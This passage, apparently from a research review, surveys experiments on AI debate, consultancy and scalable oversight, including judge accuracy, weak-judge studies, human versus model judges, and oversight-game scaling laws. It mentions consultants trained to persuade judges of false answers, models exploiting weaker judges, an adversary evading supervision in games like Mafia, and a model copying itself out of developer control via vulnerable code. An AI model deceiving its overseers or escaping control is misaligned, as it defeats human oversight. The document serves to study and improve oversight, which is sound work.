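Double consultancy adds direct comparison, since the judge reads both cases before deciding. Seeing an explicit statement from the story next to a vague hint makes the statement look stronger and the hint weaker than either would alone. This comparison produced a gain of another three points.

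Rebuttal could explain only the last two points, and it may not explain even those. All three forms of consultancy used a model trained to persuade the judge unopposed, while the debate model was trained against an opponent. During training, the debate model almost doubled the amount it quoted from the story, while the consultant began to quote less. The debaters' speeches may therefore have been better before anyone replied to them. When Arnesen and colleagues cut the debates to one turn, so that neither side could respond to the other, the judge was just as accurate.

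This is hard to reconcile with the original argument for debate, which depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either their debaters failed to refute each other properly or the judge did not use the refutations. A model with 8 billion parameters may be bad at rebuttal. Human debaters are probably better at it. Michael and colleagues found that judges had stopped after the opening statements in a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly, and classed stopping that early as an error. But nobody has run the same four-way comparison with human debaters.

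An opponent may matter more during training than in the debate itself. The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debate model trained, although the model never saw the correct answers. Training also made the consultant more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate. The debate model's success carried over well to a judge it had not trained against, while the consultant's carried over much less. This suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked on the judge it trained against.

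### Which consultant should debate have to beat?

All these comparisons use assigned consultancy. With a model that is right on 80% of questions, a judge who always defers scores 50% in assigned consultancy and 80% in open consultancy. If the judge scores 77% in debate, that is 27 points better than the assigned baseline but 3 points worse than the open one. Kenton and colleagues themselves call assigned consultancy a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. This is usually open consultancy.

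Besides realism, Roger's case for open consultancy rests on the consultant's incentives. In the version Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant's reward depends on how convinced the judge is, and after training the developer accepts whichever answer the consultant picks. If the best argument for the true answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for the false one, the consultant gets the most reward by defending the true answer, even if it has a hidden aim that a false answer would serve.

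Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. If true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single question is mostly chance, a debate does little better than a coin toss. The consultant can't predict the chance part, so its best policy is to defend the true answer every time. An open consultant can also work through a long calculation before it commits to an answer, whereas a debater with an assigned answer has little use for a calculation that might come out against it. But by the same reasoning, training teaches the consultant to choose the false answer when that is easier to defend.

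Khan disputes the idea that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, a plausible proof that it is irrational, but would have to choose if shown both together. Open consultancy relies on the truth being more convincing even when the judge hears only one side, and on this view one can't assume that. Debaters could also learn from the judge's verdicts which answers to choose, which would give debate some of the benefits of open consultancy. The fairest comparison may therefore be between trained debate and trained consultancy, both with a free choice of answer.

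The main defence of assigned answers is statistical. Because the judge starts from even odds in both protocols, any difference in accuracy comes from the protocol and not from the model's reliability. Assignment also gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 open consultancies contain only about 10 wrong answers, while 200 assigned ones contain 100. Ten is too few to distinguish a judge who catches a third of them from one who catches half. This is a good reason to use assigned consultancy to study how judges handle falsehoods, but it doesn't show that debate would improve on the way people use chatbots now.

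Assigned wrong answers are also easier to catch than ones a model chooses itself. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse on wrong answers in open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, than in assigned consultancy. They think this is because a model tends to choose wrongly on hard questions, while random assignment puts wrong answers on easy questions as well.

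The same study compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, where the consultant usually chose correctly. Debate would be the better source of training rewards if the main danger is that judges accept wrong answers. The study does not test Roger's proposal, because its consultants followed prompts and had not learned from the judge's reactions.

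### Scoring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that avoids deciding how often the consultant should be wrong. They ask how much more a model gains under a protocol by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

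Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the model does better by arguing for the true answer. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes everything, both are 1 and the score is 0, however truthful the model is.

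A judge can score high accuracy by simply deferring to the debater. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been just as accurate.

This is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the earlier debate experiments don't extend to other protocols. In a debate where identical debaters write their statements at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side each model argues. The two probabilities then come from one verdict and add up to 1, so judge accuracy and the agent score difference measure much the same thing. In consultancy, judge accuracy depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Researchers either fix that at half or let it depend on how honest current models are, and future models may be less honest.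 The gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore mixes the effect of the protocol with an assumption about the consultant.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with a calculator. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4. A judge who read no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. They conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have played a part, since the consultant was told that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that its arguments needn't be correct, while the single arguments were written under a different prompt.

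The lead over the unaided judge is small, and the judge could answer most of the questions alone. The measure also works only if the model can argue convincingly for either side on request. If a model lies badly when prompted, as GPT-4 did in 2023, *p*(false) will be too low, and the protocol will seem to reward honesty more than it would with a capable liar. Because the score is an average over questions, it can also be high for a protocol that rewards lying on a few of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future tests also look at the worst scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

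## Five pairs of debater and judge with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave little reliable help to judges who could already see everything the debaters saw. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions where it does help. They compared debate with open consultancy on five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate produced large gains for three pairs and no detectable gain for the other two.

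### The tasks and the pairs

One model, the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether the answer is right and argues for its view. The judge reads the problem, the answer and the exchange, then rules the answer correct or incorrect. The prompts tell the critic that it loses if it objects to an answer the judge accepts, so it has no reason to object to everything. In open consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer.

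For code, the experiment used 976 programming-competition problems from the CodeContests+ collection, and a program ran each answer against hidden tests. For logic, it used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

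| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points (p = 0.003) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
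| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |

The last two results don't rule out a small benefit. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

Macro-F1 stops a judge from scoring well just by accepting every answer, but it favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. If half the answers are right, a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% of answers at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more willing to accept answers, so debate could have gained from this bias, but it seems to have gained very little. For the larger Qwen pair, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would have produced a difference of about 1 point, compared with the actual difference of 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points on all three successful pairs.

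### Fewer wrong answers accepted

About a quarter of Qwen3.5-122B's answers to the code problems were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 60% of those wrong answers after consultancy and a third after debate, and it rarely rejected right answers, at about the same rate in both formats. The Gemini and Opus judges also accepted far fewer wrong answers after debate, without rejecting more right ones.

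One programming problem shows how a critic can achieve this. The problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* nodes and each of the others has one. The proposer's code ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, found no error and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out that the lower bound was wrong, the judge derived the bound itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the code.

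The judge had to check only one small claim rather than solve the whole problem, much as the judge in the prime-counting example has to check only one number.

The Opus result looks different if the baseline is a judge who sees only the answer. In that format, Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the right answers. Adding the critic's opening statement almost eliminated those mistakes, but the judge also accepted slightly more wrong answers, so the critic mainly made this judge more willing to accept answers. Debate protected the judge from the proposer's one-sided defence, but a developer worried about rewarding bad answers might have done slightly better by showing it no arguments at all.

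### Solving a problem and checking an answer

The gap between the debater's and the judge's solve rates does not explain which pairs benefited. The gap was 9 points for both the larger Qwen pair, which gained a lot, and the gpt-oss pair, which gained nothing measurable. It was 13 points for the smaller Qwen pair, which also gained nothing.

A model with a low solve rate isn't necessarily a poor judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles, yet it judged about three-quarters of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers correctly with no help. All five debaters were also better at checking answers than at producing them, but this didn't distinguish the pairs either, because a debater can be good at checking and still be no better at it than the judge.

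Elasky and colleagues therefore compared the critic's own verdicts with those of a judge shown only the answer. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the critics' scores calculated from their error rates.

| Debater / judge | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after critic's opening | Judge after full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
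| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Where debate worked, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the unaided judge. The smaller Qwen critic had almost no advantage over its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge.

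The best evidence that this margin matters comes from rerunning the first pair on the same transcripts, with Qwen3.5-122B replacing the smaller model as judge. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score after debate hardly changed. Debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3, so the better judge gained less from the same critic.

Debate's lead also depended on the judge's prompt, which originally included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. When the experimenters removed those instructions, the smaller Qwen judge improved after consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14 points to about 7. With both the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the lead was 2 points and no longer significant. Much of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing an answer when it was given only one side's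 argument.

The margin also tracks the gain partly because of how the two are calculated. The margin is the critic's score minus the unaided judge's score, and the gain is the judge's score after debate minus its score after consultancy. Both tend to be larger when the judge is bad at checking answers alone. The margin is still useful for deciding where to try debate, but this overlap makes its close fit to five results less impressive.

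### Checking the critic's claim

A better critic doesn't help if the judge ignores a correct objection. In one programming problem, the proposer's code printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The gpt-oss critic pointed out that the code failed on this input. The judge replied with a table of checks, in which it wrongly described the code as having a special rule for 0, and accepted the code with 99% confidence.

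Elasky and colleagues propose, as a second condition for debate to help, that the judge must check the critic's objection and not just repeat it. They had a Claude Opus model review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that benefited from debate had done some in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. No person checked the Opus model's labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is more informative than the exact percentages.

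The five pairs can't show whether either condition would be enough without the other, because both judges that checked less in debate also had critics that were little or no better than they were. Separating the conditions would take one pair in which the critic is clearly better than the judge but the judge doesn't check, and another in which the judge checks carefully but the critic is poor.

It is also unclear how much the successful judges' checking contributed. After debate, each scored within about 3 points of its critic, which is roughly what it would have scored by copying the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues later acknowledged that the judges may mostly have been accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them. Copying worked well because the critic was usually right and had no reason to mislead. If the critic were trained to win, a judge that copied it would only be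 trusting one model instead of another.

### Without rebuttals

After the critic's opening statement, the proposer and critic could answer each other. Removing these rebuttals made no significant difference for the three successful pairs, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. For the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed many more verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, but did not make the verdicts more accurate overall.

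Arnesen and colleagues had found the same for debates about stories. Leaving out the rebuttals also makes the protocol cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique and a verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, and a full debate cost 6 cents. The benefit did not come simply from using more computation, at least on code. When a second independent consultant replaced the critic, the larger Qwen judge did not significantly improve and Qwen3-4B got worse.

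Rebuttals may be more useful when a developer optimises answers to please the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions to each problem and favouring those that did best with a weaker judge. In its tests, adding a rebuttal to the critique made the selected solutions more accurate on coding problems and ARC puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. The main test covered only 28 questions. In actual training, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that the model learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, but that an extra round of debate could compensate.

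### Other models and other answer keys

Debate had done much worse a few months earlier, in February 2026, when Elasky and Nakasako tested smaller models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families on coding problems and ARC puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. In the most striking case, two GPT-5 debaters had each written a wrong solution to a coding problem. The judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes that one of them is right.

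The later paper by Elasky and colleagues attributes much of the poor result to the benchmark. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that gave ten and the judge accepted it, so the test marked all of them wrong. The researchers reviewed all 1,140 problems in the benchmark and flagged 57% for unclear instructions, faulty tests or other defects. Bad tests can't be the whole explanation, though, since the judge faced the same tests in consultancy and did far better.

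Scoring judges against a correct answer key may still not reward good criticism. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. If a critic exposes such a step and the judge rejects the answer because of it, the judge is marked wrong even though the flaw is real.

They later added mathematics results for the Qwen and gpt-oss pairs anyway. The gpt-oss judge, which had gained nothing on code, scored 0.75 with the answer alone, 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy. Debate left its score unchanged, while consultancy lowered it. The larger Qwen judge did improve, from 0.64 with the answer alone to 0.69 after debate.

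In all these experiments, the critic and the proposer were the same model. Critics missed flaws more often than they invented them, and the Opus critic accepted about half of the proposer's wrong answers. A critic model from another developer might catch some of these errors, or it might raise objections that the judge finds harder to follow.

### A check before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate to label answers for training. A developer would take a small set of problems from the intended kind of work, with known answers, and compare the critic's verdicts with the unaided judge's. They would then run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either condition fails, adding more rounds is unlikely to help.

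The sample can't be too small. With 120 puzzles, the gain for the Gemini pair could plausibly have been between 6 and 23 points, so a sample of that size would miss many modest benefits. Finding known answers is harder, because a developer who wants help judging research plans may have an answer key only for simpler work, where the critic's advantage could be quite different. The check also has to use the judge who will do the real work, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people and weaker models respond differently to the same kind of debate.

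## The same debates judged by people and by weaker models

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to people and to eight language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People became more accurate on average, while the change in the models' accuracy ranged from a modest gain to a large loss.

### Ten topics and two beliefs

The debates cover ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including mirror life, exascale computing and nuclear fusion. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions, ten on each development. Each question has a true statement and a false one, and each statement fits a broader belief about the topic. For supersonic aircraft, the true belief is that people have built them, and the false belief is that nobody has built a reliable one. One question is about American policy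 in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Anyone who holds the false belief will probably prefer the false statement.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and was also the consultant in assigned consultancy. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to argue from the broad belief behind its statement. No domain expert checked the statements.

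Before seeing any arguments, people chose between the two broad beliefs and then between the two specific statements. Recording each judge's first answer shows who changed their mind and in which direction, whereas an unaided baseline shows only the average effect of a debate. If 20 judges abandon a wrong answer and 20 abandon a right one, accuracy stays the same even though 40 people have changed their minds. The researchers also kept the numbers of people with true and false broad beliefs roughly equal. This balance matters because when nearly all judges start out right, a debate can raise their accuracy only slightly but can lower it a lot.

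### Corrections and losses among people

The study collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. In the main debate condition, 92 people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. In consultancy, 80 people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one, so consultancy changed many answers without improving accuracy overall. Average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy and by 10 after debate.

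The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the effect of debate, because that group happened to start low. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither gain was significant alone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, as 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. It is less certain that debate helped people more than consultancy did, because only 80 people were in the consultancy group and the true effect of consultancy could plausibly also have been a gain of about ten points.

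Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit appeared to carry over to related questions. A further 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. The adjusted p-value is 1.0, and the plausible range for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the results are compatible with a useful transfer and with none. Some transfer would not be very surprising, since the debaters had to argue about the broad belief as well as the specific statement. For example, learning that Concorde carried passengers is relevant to other questions about supersonic aircraft.

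### Judges who already knew most of the answers

The larger models were far more accurate than people at the start. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Comparing these changes with people's 16-point gain is misleading, because a judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points.

It is fairer to compare judges separately on the answers they had wrong before the debate and the answers they had right. People in the main debate condition corrected 35% of their wrong answers and switched from right to wrong on 11% of the others. A judge with the same rates who started with 85 right answers out of 100 would lose about nine of them and correct about five of the other 15, ending at 81%. Debate would make this judge less accurate, even though the judge responds to arguments in the same way. At these rates, debate helps only judges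 who start below about 77%.

The counts below follow from the published percentages. The models received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate condition | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41% → 58% |
| People, all three groups | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 48% → 59% |
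| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 85% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 93% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 92% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 86% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85% → 79% |

Four of the five models corrected their wrong answers at least about as often as people did, and all five changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 looks clearly worse than people at correcting itself, and that comparison rests on 28 wrong answers. The samples are effectively even smaller, because each model judged most debates twice, with the arguments in a different order. The questions a model gets wrong may also be unusually hard or have doubtful answer keys. Even so, for the larger models, these results don't support the claim in the paper's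 title.

They do support it for the three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 59% and Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%, although only Gemma's loss was significant. These models had plenty of room to improve. The order of the arguments caused much of the trouble for Llama and Gemma. Llama was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, compared with 68% and 27% for Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant effect of order.

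### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

Carro and colleagues assigned each model a true or false broad belief in its instructions so that the models would start out wrong as often as people did. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022), close to the gain for all three groups of people. The other three models' accuracy hardly changed overall.

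Those averages combine opposite movements. With a true belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 86% to 99%, and with a false one it fell from 17% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. If these were ordinary beliefs, the result would be alarming, because debate would be reinforcing the errors it is supposed to correct.

But a prompt that assigns a judge a belief also instructs it to act on that belief. The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and, after the debate, to consider only that belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. The judge could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false answer may have been persuaded by the false case, or may have been following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also tried changing the small models' internal activations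 to resemble those of a chosen persona, but debate didn't significantly improve accuracy under any of these methods.

A better test would use questions that models get wrong about half the time without being told what to believe. The questions Khan and colleagues asked about hidden stories come close, because neither people nor models could know the answers in advance. Debate helped both on those questions.

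### Debates about COVID-19

In the closest earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The sceptics thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant.

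Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. In another 448 sessions, which used consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, but the 5-point difference was not significant.

In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often changed the judge's mind. When the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended up wrong in half of the 140 sessions. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched in three-quarters of the 83 sessions. Across all sessions, judges sided with the consultant about 73% of the time. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, but because the consultant was wrong about half the time, judges switched to the wrong answer roughly as often as they switched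 to the right one.

Rahman and colleagues' result looks like a larger confirmation of Carro and colleagues' result for people, but the study's design weakens it. Rahman and colleagues ran consultancy first, with 68 judges, and then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore already had practice. They weren't much more accurate before the debates, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. In the later study, separate groups of people took part in debate and consultancy, and the researchers didn't select the debate group for its reasoning.

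The debaters on COVID-19 could also cite web sources. There were plenty of sources for the true side, but the researchers often had to search unreliable sites for material supporting the false side. If the honest debater had better evidence, these debates were easier to judge than debates where both sides can find reputable sources. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no sources.

The two studies also balanced different things. In the earlier one, sceptics started at 62% accuracy on the specific COVID-19 claims and people with mainstream views at 64%, so a person's general outlook did little to predict whether they would judge a claim correctly. In the later study's main debate condition, people with the false broad belief started at 20% and those with the true one at 62%. The later study is therefore the stronger test of whether debate can overcome a false belief that bears directly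 on the question. People with the false belief improved to 44%, but the gain was not significant for that group alone.

### Models standing in for people

Model judges did well on the COVID-19 claims. After debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8% without a persona, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when its prompt described a participant's background and views and the debaters could see that description. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models that did badly in the later study, reached 70.7%, 19 points above its score after consultancy. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why it did well here and badly there.

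A model can be as accurate as people and still judge individual debates differently. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judge on 68% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% even if their mistakes were unrelated. With the persona, agreement was 66%, compared with about 61% expected from the accuracies alone. Giving GPT-4o a person's beliefs therefore made it more accurate, but no better at predicting what that person would decide after a debate.

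Studies of ordinary persuasion support the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. Eight models judged whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. Their agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they agreed with one another much more. People responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

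*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read comments on topics such as universal basic income. When the models knew a person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the final one. They still changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the most convincing comments were unrelated to people's. Adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help.

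The two studies show that a model judge is a poor substitute for a person when the experiment is meant to predict how people will react. They don't show that models are bad judges of truth, because neither study had correct answers to check the judges against. A developer who plans to use a model as the overseer can still test that model directly.

### Panels of judges

Adding more judges might help if their mistakes differ. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more (p = 0.028 for both). Weighting by confidence made only two more groups correct after the debate. The members of each group never met, and their gain over single judges is about what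 we would expect from independent votes, since three people who are each right 59% of the time would have a correct majority 63% of the time.

Discussing the debate did not help people judge it more accurately. After groups of two to four people discussed it online, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. When people discussed it with two language models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

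Voting produced no significant gain in panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, where two were assigned one belief and the third the opposing one. When the judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell during deliberation from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong.

Judges in the minority switched sides mostly because they were outnumbered. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, 25% of minority judges switched during deliberation, compared with 8% of majority judges. Minority judges with a true assigned belief switched more often than those with a false one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and the judges assigned false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly.

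Panels that mixed different models reversed the pattern. With seven judges, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and judges in the minority switched to the majority view more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas.

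Mixing models has limits, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

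Human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours people because Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

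## Oversight games across a range of model capability

Most debate experiments compare a few judges with a few stronger models, so they can't show how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having 14 language models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's supervision. They estimated how the overseer's chance of winning changes with both sides' ability, then used the estimates to calculate whether a chain of models, each overseeing the next, could supervise a model far more capable than the first overseer.

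They were motivated by the numerical limits on failure that regulators set for other dangerous technologies. American rules, for example, require civil aircraft to have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours. Most arguments that weak models could safely oversee strong ones had included no numbers.

### From win rates to ratings

In each game, nearly every model plays the overseer against every model in the role of adversary. With 14 models this gives up to 196 win rates, which Engels and colleagues summarise with Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues did for their debaters. Each model gets two ratings, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model may be good at one role and bad at the other. The overseer's chance of winning is

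*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

where *O* is the overseer's rating and *A* is the adversary's. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. If it is 200 points ahead, its chance is 76%. Only differences count, so adding 100 points to every rating changes nothing. The researchers chose the ratings that best matched all the observed win rates together.

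A single number for each role can't represent an overseer that easily catches one adversary but misses another with the same rating. Averaging also hides any effect of blind spots that particular models share.

To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1103 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. A gap of that size means voters would prefer the stronger model's reply about 83% of the time.

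Engels and colleagues then plotted each model's rating in a role against its general rating and fitted a line with a floor and a ceiling. Below some level of ability, *g*₁, a model is too weak to play at all and its rating stays at the floor. Above another level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows and its rating stays at the ceiling. In between,

rating = floor + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

where *g* is the model's general rating and *α* is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points in general ability gains 50 in the role. The researchers kept the floor or the ceiling only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

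The first test used a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting to 21, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The results showed a floor, where the weakest models often wrote programs that made illegal moves; a slope, where the middle group improved steadily with general ability; and a ceiling, where the strongest models found the winning strategy and could improve no further.

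### Four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers look for one hidden mafioso. The mafioso kills a villager each night, and each day the surviving players talk and vote somebody out. The villagers win if they vote out the mafioso, and the mafioso wins if only one villager is left. One model plays all five villagers and acts as the overseer. Models' ratings in both roles rose with their general ability, but the villager ratings rose faster, so detection improved more than deception.

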